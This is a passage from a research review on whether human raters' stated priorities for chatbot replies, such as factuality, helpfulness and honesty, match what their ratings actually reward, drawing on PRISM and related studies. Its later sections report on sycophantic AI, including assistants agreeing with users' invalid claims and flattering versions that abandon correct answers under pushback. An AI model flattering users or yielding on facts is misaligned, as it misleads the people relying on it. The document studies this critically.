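PRISM is much less suitable for this. Its raters seem to differ in how much they reward length, but most held only about six conversations. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each rater's conversations in half and estimated the rater's length weight from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.02.

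### Checking features against raters' explanations

Some Community Alignment raters also explained in writing why they chose a response. Movva and colleagues didn't use these explanations to find the features, so they could use them to test the features. For 5,000 choices, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features active in that pair of responses. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that were inactive in the pair.

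The difference is far too large to be chance, but the test is lenient. The language model was told to ignore direction, so it counted a match even if the feature was "does not discuss AI" and the rater wrote that she liked the discussion of AI. The 33.3% for inactive features also suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to fit an unrelated explanation. The active features are, by construction, the main ways the responses differ, so a rater describing her favourite would probably mention some of them whether or not they determined her choice. The test is therefore good evidence that the method finds differences people notice, but weaker evidence that it finds the ones they reward.

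### Turning choices back into principles

Constitutional AI goes from written principles to judgements of responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with raters' choices and look for a short list of principles, or "constitution", from which a language model can reproduce those choices. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair of responses, sees which one the rater chose, and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
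2. Software groups together principles with similar meanings.
3. The software keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as not relevant. The researchers compare these votes with the raters' choices.
5. The researchers discard principles that don't help to predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keep the top few.

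To test the finished list, they give it to a language model and measure how often the model picks the same response as the rater.

The ranking in the fifth step favours principles that apply widely. Findeis and colleagues tested some principles on 7,490 PRISM choices. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 96.9% of them and matched the rater in 57.7% of those cases, which gives about 4,190 correct votes and 3,070 incorrect ones, or a net 1,120. A preference for numbered lists matched the rater 71.6% of the time but applied to only 17.7% of the choices, for a net 570, so it would rank lower despite being more accurate.

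An accuracy below 50% means that raters usually chose the response a principle did not favour. For example, a principle favouring "overly general and vague" responses matched raters' choices in only 26.1% of the cases where it applied. Findeis and colleagues picked these principles by hand because they looked like possible biases, so the principles are not a balanced summary of what PRISM raters want.

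The results on length agree with the regression, while those on lists are less settled. Chen and colleagues also found that raters reward lists, but on the same dataset Movva and colleagues estimate that, at equal length, responses without lists or step-by-step instructions win 5 percentage points more often. The three results don't measure quite the same thing, because Findeis and colleagues didn't adjust for length and the feature Movva and colleagues measured also involves giving a single, general answer.

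A language model can often guess what people prefer without a list of principles, so reproducing ordinary choices is weak evidence that a list is informative. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the choices in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences, so that the response people had rejected counted as the winner. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices in new pairs without a list, and 66% with a list extracted from 65 other pairs. They also created datasets that followed known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the method often recovered something close to those rules. They have extracted principles for two groups of PRISM raters too, but from very few choices.

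Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, not including PRISM, taking the top ten features or principles from each dataset. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 predicted choices after adjusting for length and for one another, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question with specifics. Each method found things the other missed, so a researcher could sensibly use both.

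### Several explanations for the same ratings

A set of principles doesn't settle which response is better when the principles conflict. Suppose the principles favour detail, lists and neutrality, and one response is more detailed and has a list while the other is more neutral. If each principle gets one vote, the first response wins two to one, but a judge who thinks neutrality matters most on that subject would choose the second.

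*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a list of principles to predict raters' choices, in PRISM and two other datasets. Given the same principles, a language model and a simple majority vote picked the same response only 73% of the time. On new pairs of responses, the language model matched raters' choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%. Part of the language model's success may therefore come from what it had already learned about good answers rather than from the principles.

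Language models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they voted for the same response about 72% of the time. When a single model was asked twice, its votes matched 80.5% of the time, so noise explains only part of the disagreement between models. Clifford and colleagues clarified some of the principles by rewriting them using examples where they had failed. This raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%, but did little to increase agreement between models.

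They also found that lists with quite different content can reproduce the ratings equally well. If one list includes a preference for detail and another a preference for thorough reasoning, both may fit, and the ratings alone can't establish which is right. Regression has a similar problem when two features usually occur together. It can separate length from relevance only because some long replies are irrelevant and some short ones are relevant.

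All three methods find correlations. If longer replies score higher, raters may like length, or they may like the extra information that longer replies usually contain. To tell these apart, a researcher could write two versions of a reply with the same information, one of them padded, and show each rater one at random. In PRISM, raters scored replies that models wrote freely, with no such control.

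More raters would not help where the responses don't vary. If all four models had told the Wellington rater that the treaty dates from 1840, her scores could not have shown how much she values a correct date.

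## Comparing stated priorities with ratings

Researchers can compare slider settings with feature weights in at least three ways, and the answers don't have to agree.

### Averages, raters and profiles

The simplest comparison is between averages. Researchers rank the attributes by average priority and by average weight, then check whether the two rankings match. They can also compare raters, checking whether someone who gives creativity a higher priority than other people do also rewards it more. This is correspondence, which γ measures. Finally, they can check whether the attributes a single rater puts highest on the sliders carry the most weight in her own ratings.

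Suppose three raters set sliders for factuality and creativity, and we know exactly how many points each rater adds to a rating for one more unit of each attribute.

| Rater | Factuality slider | Points for factuality | Creativity slider | Points for creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 95 | 6 | 60 | 3 |
| Igor | 95 | 10 | 70 | 2 |
| Joy | 95 | 14 | 80 | 1 |

On average, factuality leads creativity both on the sliders (95 to 70) and in rating points (10 to 2). Stated priorities also match ratings within each rater, since all three put factuality first and reward it most. Between raters, the relationship for creativity is reversed, with each extra 10 points on the slider going with one less rating point. Joy rewards factuality more than twice as much as Hana does, but γ can't be estimated for factuality because it measures how rating points change with the slider setting, and all three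 raters set that slider to 95.

Real raters wouldn't all stop at 95. But if Hana had stopped at 94 and Joy at 96, the slope would be 4 extra points in the ratings for every point on the slider, which would look like a very strong match between stated priorities and ratings. If their slider positions were swapped, the slope would be −4. With hundreds of raters, random differences like these average out to a γ near zero, even if every rater values factuality and rewards it.

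In PRISM, raters' average stated priorities are a poor match for what their ratings reward. Chen and colleagues report average slider scores and text-proxy weights for seven attributes, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.21, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Two attributes cause most of the disagreement. Factuality is second on the sliders, but its text proxy, the density of names and numbers, has the lowest weight. Fit with the rater's own values is last on the sliders and third by weight. The other five attributes are in nearly the same order on both lists, so the result depends heavily on whether counting names and numbers is a fair measure of factuality.

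PRISM has too few conversations per rater to compare a person's stated priorities with their own ratings. That comparison needs seven reliable weights for each rater, and six conversations aren't enough to estimate even one. Most of the evidence from PRISM is therefore about differences between raters.

### What participants said before and after

Kirk and colleagues found weak correlations between participants' answers on the survey sliders and their later judgements. They calculated these correlations across participants, after averaging each person's judgements over all their conversations. The judgements covered how well the winning replies had performed and why the participant had chosen them. These two sets of judgements correlated strongly with each other, except on safety, because a participant could find a reply very safe without giving that as a reason for choosing it.

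The survey averages and the averages for participants' reasons for choosing a reply fell in a similar order (rank correlation 0.83), so the weak correlations don't mean that participants as a group misdescribed their priorities. By the averages that Chen and colleagues report, helpfulness and fluency were the most important reasons (82.6 each) and creativity was the least important (62.1). Individual sliders, however, did little to predict whose reasons would differ from other people's.

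Fit with the participant's values was the only attribute that scored higher as a reason (67.0) than in the survey (54.2). Participants marked this reason as not applicable in 21% of conversations with no set subject but only 5% of those about their values. The higher average may therefore come partly from leaving out conversations in which values never came up.

Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations for the weak correlations, using safety as an example. A participant may struggle to say in the abstract what she wants, or may give the answer she thinks researchers want. She may care about safety but find none of the replies safe, or never raise a subject on which safety matters. Or she may care about safety but still pick an "anti-woke" model because it is more interesting to talk to in a one-off task. Her slider would be a bad description of what she wants only if she struggled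 to state it or tried to please the researchers.

This comparison is also between two kinds of statements. Participants' scores for the four replies affect it only by determining which reply each participant was asked about.

### Do the sliders predict the weights?

Chen and colleagues tested the scores directly. They took the regression that compares replies to the same prompt and let each weight depend on the rater:

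weight = β + γ × relative priority.

If β is 2 and γ is 0.5, a rater with a relative priority of +1 adds 2.5 points for each extra SD of the attribute, while one with a relative priority of −1 adds 1.5. The researchers estimated a γ for each of the seven attributes and averaged them.

Before running the test, the researchers predicted in writing that raters would give more weight to the text proxies of the attributes they prioritised. The average γ was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. It stayed between −0.04 and 0.14 when they changed the sample, the scale or the choice of proxies. They also shuffled the slider settings among participants 1,000 times, and about one shuffle in six produced an average at least as large as the real one.

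The text proxies might be the problem, so the researchers also represented each attribute in two other ways.

One was a fitted combination of all twelve features. Participants had rated how factual, creative and so on their chosen reply was, and for each attribute the researchers fitted the weighted sum of features that best predicted those ratings. They call these sums "lens composites", after a model in the psychology of judgement in which people can't see a quality such as informativeness directly and infer it from visible cues, as if looking through a lens.

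The other was a *perceived-attribute profile*, which does not use the text of the replies. For each of the 21 models, the researchers averaged other participants' ratings of how factual its replies were, how creative, and so on, so all of a model's replies have the same profile, regardless of their quality. Before averaging, they subtracted the part of each rating that the person's own priorities predicted, in case people who care about creativity, for example, tend to rate all replies as more creative. They built the profiles and the fitted combinations from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

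| How researchers represent the attribute | Average γ | Standard error | Average γ with all three in one equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fitted combination of features | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Perceived-attribute profile | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

With profiles, the correspondence is clearly positive, meaning that raters who put an attribute relatively high among their priorities gave relatively better scores to models that other people had found strong on it. In an equation that includes all three measures, the figure for profiles is 0.85 higher than the figure for text proxies, with an interval of 0.16 to 1.12 after allowing for the uncertainty in building them. The text-proxy figure is 0.08 here rather than 0.09 because the equation also adjusts for the other two measures. The figure for the fitted combinations falls between the two but isn't reliably different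 from either.

### How much is 0.93?

The best and worst replies in a conversation are typically 52 points apart on PRISM's 100-point scale. If other people judge one model to be one standard deviation (SD) more factual than another, a rater whose stated priority for factuality is one SD above average favors the more factual model by 0.93 points more than a rater with an average priority does, which is less than 2% of the typical 52-point gap. In a fairly extreme case, with raters three SDs apart in priority and models two SDs apart in how factual other people judge them to be, the difference grows to 5.6 points, or about a tenth of the gap.

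A difference this small rarely changes which reply people prefer. When Chen and colleagues added the sliders and profiles to a model that predicts how people rank new replies, its accuracy rose from 65.8% by only 0.02 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Other information about individuals doesn't help much more. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one model on participants' ratings with settings learned for each person, and another on everyone's pooled ratings. People scored the personalized model only 1.46 points higher.

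### Is it the attribute or just quality?

The 21 models' profiles are very similar across attributes, with an average correlation of 0.92. If people find a model factual, they usually find it fluent and helpful too. The 0.93 might therefore arise because raters with certain priorities are more sensitive to good models in general, rather than to factuality or creativity in particular.

Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with the wrong profile, such as the priority for safety with the profile for creativity. Over six such rearrangements, γ averaged −0.06, and the largest value was 0.28. They also subtracted each model's general quality, meaning its average over the seven attributes. The average γ was then 0.29 with a standard error of 0.08, which is smaller but still well above zero. The sliders seem to hold some information about the specific attributes they are labeled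 with.

The researchers qualify the profile result. A model's profile describes it at its best, because it draws only on winning replies. Averaging over many people also removes noise. When the researchers built the profiles twice from separate halves of the raters, correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.35 (safety) to 0.83 (fluency). The fitted combinations barely predicted the perceptions of new participants, with correlations from 0.01 to 0.12. Profiles may therefore do better partly because they are steadier measurements, and not because they come closer to what people mean by "factual". The researchers also had not planned the three-way comparison in advance, although they had planned a version of the profile test as a secondary check.

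Having only 21 models creates a further difficulty. If the models that people find most factual also share a formal tone, raters who prioritise factuality could be rewarding the tone instead.

### Why the text proxies fail

A proxy can reveal a match between raters' stated priorities and their ratings only if it tracks what they perceive. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether participants rated the winning reply higher on an attribute when it had more of a feature than the losing replies did. The table gives standardised associations with the other eleven features held constant, and a value of 0 means no link.

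| Attribute that participants rated | Text proxy | Link with the proxy | Feature with the strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Informational density | 0.01 | Length (+0.09) |
| Helpfulness | Relevance to the prompt | 0.01 | Lists and headings (+0.07) |
| Fluency | Coherence | 0.09 | Coherence (+0.09) |
| Diversity | Viewpoint phrases | 0.08 | Length (+0.09) |
| Creativity | Lexical diversity | 0.01 | Lists and headings (+0.06) |
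| Safety | Caution phrases | −0.01 | Coherence (+0.04) |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the rater's self-description | 0.02 | Refusal language (−0.04) |

Only coherence and viewpoint phrases are noticeably linked to the attributes they stand in for. People found longer replies more factual and replies with lists and headings more helpful, while the features chosen to represent factuality and helpfulness made almost no difference. The Wellington rater, who found the long reply with the wrong date more informative, may have been typical.

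Suppose that raters who prioritise factuality add 5 more points than other people for each SD of *perceived* factuality, which would be a very strong correspondence between stated priorities and ratings. If one SD more names and numbers raises perceived factuality by only 0.01 SDs, these raters will add only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 more points than other people for each SD of names and numbers. An effect that small is undetectable in PRISM, so a γ of zero for this proxy would not be evidence that the raters had misdescribed themselves.

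All the links in the table are weak. Most participants gave the winning reply high marks, which leaves little variation to explain. Using the winning reply's own features instead of its differences from the losing replies gives somewhat larger figures: 0.16 between length and perceived factuality, and −0.12 between refusal language and perceived helpfulness. The link between relevance and perceived helpfulness is also stronger, at 0.07, but the link between informational density and perceived factuality is still zero.

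Nobody checked whether the longer replies were more accurate. They may have been, or their extra detail may have made them seem well informed. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade conversations from 1 to 10 for specificity, meaning concrete content that fits the question rather than platitudes. At equal length, each extra grade of specificity went with a rater score 4.9 points higher, more than twice the increase for a grade of sycophancy. People probably like long replies partly for their specific content, which counting capitalised words doesn't measure well.

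### Asking for shorter answers

After each conversation, participants wrote a few lines about what had been good, bad or missing, and some brought up length themselves. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests for shorter or longer replies in this feedback. The rules flagged at least one request for a shorter reply from 7% of participants and at least one for a longer reply from 24%. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about three-quarters of the flagged requests were genuine, but that the rules had caught only about a fifth of all the requests in the texts.

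For each conversation, the researchers calculated how often the participant had asked for shorter rather than longer replies in their other conversations. Participants one standard deviation (SD) higher on this measure added 0.78 fewer points to their ratings for each SD of reply length. The average was 5.56 points, so most of them still rated longer replies higher, but by a smaller margin. The result was similar (0.68 fewer points) when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, which rules out the possibility that participants were describing ratings they had already given.

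Oddly, participants' requests about length had no detectable link with how they had rated length in the same conversation. Some people may have complained about length because they had just picked a long reply as the best and then had to read more like it.

When the researchers put relative priorities and requests in the same equation, the requests predicted the weight on length as well as before, and the priorities added no detectable information (p = 0.17). Raw slider scores did add information, mainly because people who wanted an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

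The requests predicted a taste for length better than the sliders did, as might be expected, since the requests were about length and the sliders weren't. Participants also made the requests after seeing some replies, but set the sliders before seeing any. The result therefore doesn't show that concrete questions work and abstract ones don't, and a slider labelled "short answers" might have done just as well. Still, a developer can't work out how long someone wants answers to be from how much they say they value factuality or helpfulness.

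### The reasons people give

Chen and colleagues found that participants' stated reasons for choosing a reply had little to do with how its measured features differed from those of the replies they rejected. The association between a reason, such as factuality, and the matching text proxy was 0.031, and for length it was 0.045. The association between a reason and how well the participant thought the reply had performed on that attribute was 0.55. When the researchers controlled for that perception, the two text associations fell to 0.013 and 0.026.

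When all seven perceptions were considered together, each reason was associated with the perception of its own attribute (from 0.20 for safety to 0.58 for diversity) and hardly at all with the other six. This pattern wouldn't appear if raters just moved every slider to the right when they liked a reply.

But participants answered both sets of questions on the same page, about the same reply, in nearly the same words. Someone who has just rated a reply as very factual may conclude that factuality was a reason for choosing it. The 0.55 is therefore good evidence that people's reasons fit their reported perceptions, but weak evidence that those perceptions caused the choice. Movva and colleagues matched explanations to text more successfully, at 60.4%, but their raters described the differences they noticed in their own words and didn't have to sum them up as "factual" or "creative".

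### Three explanations for the weak match

Researchers usually explain a weak match between stated priorities and ratings in one of three ways: raters don't know what drives their judgements, the researchers measured the wrong thing, or raters had no settled preferences to begin with. The second explanation has the most support in PRISM, but it leaves much of the mismatch unexplained.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements. In their account, people asked for reasons offer a plausible theory of what should have mattered, and their answers are accurate only when that theory is correct. A PRISM participant who prefers bullet points could therefore sincerely report a preference for helpfulness.

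Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much more self-knowledge than this view suggests. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers worked out each person's actual weights from the choices and correlated them with that person's report. PRISM has too little data for this comparison. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

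About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, so they only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer to guess the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants weren't just inferring their weights from their choices.

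This makes it hard to argue that people are generally unaware of what they weigh. But these participants had several advantages over PRISM's. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose, showed them the attributes as a list, and asked about choices they had just made. PRISM's participants set their sliders before they saw any replies, and then had to infer from a paragraph of prose whether it was factual. People who know that they care about kitchens can still be unaware that they favour replies with headings.

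**Measurement mismatch.** If researchers have been measuring the wrong thing, the match should improve as their measures get closer to what raters perceive. The rise from 0.08 to 0.42 to 0.93 fits this well, as does the failure of most proxies to track perceptions. But averaging also makes measurements steadier, which could explain some of the rise, and even the best measure gives a weak match.

Mismeasurement may also affect the clearest example of a gap outside PRISM. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their habits and tastes, then had each reader choose one text from each of 100 pairs. Adding the survey answers to a model of the choices didn't reliably improve on a model trained only on the person's own choices. However, the survey asked about qualities such as a gripping plot and rich characters, which are hard to judge in the 150-word literary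 extracts the readers compared. The researchers also turned each reader's survey into 93 numbers, which is more than the number of readers, so a model could easily miss a real connection.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever seems relevant at the time. On this view, a person's slider setting and rating may disagree because the person constructed each one separately. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

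Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They separate the two mainly by content, assuming that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so the proportions partly reflect that assumption. PRISM participants also rated opening replies side by side, so a plain greeting might reasonably score anywhere from 10 to 100 depending on how good the other three replies were.

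Random inconsistency in how raters set the sliders pulls the estimate of γ towards zero, because some of the apparent differences between raters are then accidents that predict nothing. Nobody knows how much inconsistency there is, because PRISM participants set the sliders only once, even those who returned for PRISM-X. Random inconsistency in the ratings makes the estimate less certain but doesn't pull it towards zero, so it can't by itself explain a low γ.

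Preferences that change with the situation are a more serious problem for any general statement of priorities. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight a person gives to length varies about as much from one conversation to the next as it does between people. Some of the variation between conversations is predictable from the subject. Each SD of length raised ratings by 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial subjects than in those on a free subject, and each SD of refusal language lowered them by 1.18 points less. A rater who dislikes refusals about recipes may accept one about abortion, and a single slider for helpfulness can't record both preferences.

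However, raters' tastes are partly stable. The same analysis found lasting differences in how much people reward length, and data simulated without such differences never came close to reproducing the result.

The comparison also depends on which behaviour is measured. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared several measures of which of four models a participant liked best. In 72.3% of cases, participants would pay most for the model they rated highest. But their ratings, rankings and willingness to pay matched their behaviour in only 30% to 39% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. Behaviour here included which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote to it. A slider that predicted ratings perfectly could therefore still poorly predict which assistant someone would talk to.

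## Factuality, honesty and creativity

Stated priorities match ratings better for some attributes than for others. The table gives Chen and colleagues' estimates of γ for each attribute, with standard errors in brackets. The estimates are in points per standard deviation (SD) of the attribute for each extra unit of relative priority.

| Attribute | Text proxy | Fitted combination of features | Perceived-attribute profile |
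|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.69 (0.30) | 0.39 (0.35) | 1.50 (0.39) |
| Fluency | 0.13 (0.26) | 0.28 (0.37) | 1.43 (0.34) |
| Diversity | 0.10 (0.21) | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.94 (0.28) |
| Safety | 0.20 (0.17) | 0.63 (0.20) | 0.88 (0.27) |
| Factuality | −0.30 (0.28) | 0.15 (0.33) | 0.71 (0.34) |
| Creativity | −0.24 (0.17) | 0.33 (0.24) | 0.31 (0.30) |
| Reflects my values | 0.02 (0.19) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.17 (0.29) |

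The text-proxy column comes from an equation with only the proxies. The other two columns come from an equation with all three measures, in which the text-proxy figure for factuality is −0.36.

Raters who prioritise helpfulness, fluency, diversity or safety clearly favour models that other people found strong on those attributes. The result for factuality is borderline. Its profile figure is just over twice its standard error, which would be statistically significant if Chen and colleagues had tested only factuality, but isn't after the usual correction for testing seven attributes. Raters who prioritise creativity or fit with their own values show no detectable preference for models that others found strong on those attributes.

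Differences in noise between profiles don't explain the order of the rows, since the safety profiles were the least repeatable and safety still shows a clear match. Small differences between rows mean little. For example, factuality is 0.40 above creativity, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.45.

### Factuality

Nearly half of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness before anyone suggested it. But neither the text proxy nor the profile measures whether a reply is true, so even a strong match between the slider and the profile wouldn't show that raters reward accuracy.

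Suppose few raters know the date of the Treaty of Waitangi, and one model's fluent answer wrongly gives it as 1845. Other participants judge the model to be factual, and raters who care about facts give it higher scores. γ is then positive, even though all of them have rewarded a mistake.

Chen and colleagues found no sign that raters who care about facts give long replies extra credit (−0.03, with a standard error of 0.36), even though length is the feature most closely linked to perceived factuality. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

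Confident wording could mislead raters too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), which Chen and colleagues cite, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Later experiments have compared the effects of correctness and confidence more directly.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read the record of a puzzle game in which a Helper tells a Worker where to put a piece. They saw the Worker's latest message and decided whether to accept the move. The message varied between groups, and one group could also see the board.

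| What participants saw | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| More detailed message | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Hedged message | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Message hedged according to the model's own uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Visible board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With a generic message, participants accepted wrong moves as often as correct ones. Hedged messages helped them tell the two apart about as well as seeing the board did. But when the model's own uncertainty determined which messages were hedged, participants rated the Worker as just as unsure and were much worse at spotting mistakes, presumably because the hedges matched the wrong moves less reliably. Hedging therefore needs to appear where the errors are to make people better judges.

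The detailed messages sounded as confident as the generic ones, but participants accepted wrong moves 21 percentage points less often when the messages were detailed, probably because the details gave them something to check against the instruction. The density of names and numbers in a PRISM reply might help knowledgeable raters in the same way, but not other raters.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. They were more confident in their decisions when the advice was correct, but the AI's certainty affected their confidence more. Certainty accounted for 12% of the relevant variation in confidence (partial η²) and correctness for 3%. The shifts were small, at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

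Neither experiment recorded how people rated the answers, so the results can't be used to estimate how much confidence or truth affects ratings. They do suggest that raters who can't check an answer have little reason to mark down a confident mistake.

Graduates asked for truthfulness more often than other PRISM participants, and Latin Americans less often, but both results cover only what people say they want. Chen and colleagues don't report the factuality coefficient by group, and the PRISM data could reveal only a very large difference between groups. Splitting the sample into two equal groups would raise the standard error from 0.34 to about 0.48 for each. The two coefficients would then have to differ by about 1.3, nearly twice the coefficient for the whole sample, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

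### Honesty

None of PRISM's sliders covers honesty. The factuality slider is the closest, but an assistant can be dishonest without stating a false fact, for example by praising a weak poem. Someone could set factuality to 100 and still not want to hear that her business plan is bad. The free-text answers are more helpful because some participants asked for an AI that admits when it doesn't know, but few answers were that detailed.

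Researchers have more evidence on the other side of the comparison, namely whether raters reward agreement over candour. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this in three datasets of human preferences:

- **HH-RLHF**, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses.
- **Chatbot Arena**, in which members of the public voted between responses to their own prompts.
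- **Community Alignment**, in which annotators from five countries chose among four responses. The researchers split these choices into pairs.

The researchers kept only the conversations in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader then gave each claim a label, such as valid, invalid or contested, and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The researchers call it "inappropriate agreement" when a response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

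The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred the more agreeable response | Equally agreeable | Preferred the less agreeable response | Gap | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
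| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. When users make valid factual claims, for instance, the gap is +14.5 in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Favoring agreement in these cases is not favoring flattery, because the user is right. Raters also tended to reject responses that challenged users without good reason.

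The last column of the table supports this conclusion less than it appears to. The gaps there are small largely because the two responses in most pairs don't differ on inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, both responses or neither agreed inappropriately 84.8% of the time. When exactly one did, raters chose it 58% of the time, almost the same as the 59% for agreeable responses in general. The figure is 55% for Chatbot Arena and is close to even only in Community Alignment.

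In Chatbot Arena, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, more agreeable responses led by 23.4 points, a larger lead than for valid factual claims. For the same kinds of invalid claims, more agreeable responses led by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

The grader also judged from the conversation how open the user was to disagreement, which allows a rough comparison of what people say they want and what they reward. In Chatbot Arena, where the person who writes the prompt also votes, agreeable responses to valid claims led by 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and by 13.4 when the user seemed open to it. When an open user made an invalid claim, the less agreeable response led by only 3.5 points. People who signal that they want to be corrected may therefore reward correction a little more. In the other two datasets,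 though, raters slightly favoured agreement with invalid claims even when the user seemed open to disagreement.

The main grader's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. On the preference data, though, three AI graders agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa between 0.39 and 0.52), and the main grader flagged 42% of responses, compared with 31% for the grader that flagged the fewest. By all three graders' labels, preferred responses were more agreeable on average in every dataset, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size within particular kinds of claim is less so.

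Raters who choose responses that agree with them may still be trying to choose the truth. A rater who believes a false claim will probably think that a response endorsing it is accurate. She could want honesty above everything else and still reward the wrong response without seeing a conflict.

Community Alignment includes annotators from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for the American annotators separately but don't compare countries. On contested factual claims, the Americans slightly favoured the less agreeable response (a gap of −4.4, compared with +1.1 for all annotators). The American figure comes from only 684 pairs, many of them from the same choices, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

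### Saying what you want and then choosing

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports what people said they want from an AI and the choices that different people made. In the survey, 228 American adults described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important it would be to get various kinds of support from someone close to them, and the others rated the same kinds of support from an AI. People rated emotional support 0.77 SDs less important from an AI than from a person, and validation and recognition of their strengths 0.64 SDs less important. They rated practical advice equally important from both.

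Another 500 Americans discussed a personal problem in three short conversations with unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One version agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

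The survey compared AI with friends and family, so a lower rating for AI doesn't mean that people think validation from it is unimportant. The survey also had no question about candour. The results therefore don't show that people say they don't want validation from an AI and then choose it. The percentages also can't show whether individuals chose something other than what they said they wanted. The 45% who chose one of the other versions could be exactly the people who would have said they wanted candour, in which case everyone's choice would match their stated preference.

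Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, report a similar conflict. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which were told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to flatter mildly, to flatter strongly, or, for the baseline, given no special instructions. When simulated users repeatedly pushed wrong answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strong flatterer 8.7%. Then 200 Americans each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points less respectful, 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 points less trustworthy than the baseline.

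However, the participants never saw the factual test. They discussed matters of opinion, so the accurate version had no correct answers to defend. That version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of agreement and tone. Their evidence that people want truthfulness comes from Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who studied different people two or three years earlier. Naveed and Fain therefore show that participants liked a less agreeable assistant less, but not that those participants had asked for a more candid one.

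Studies of whether people like flattery appear to disagree. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants, if anything, slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual.

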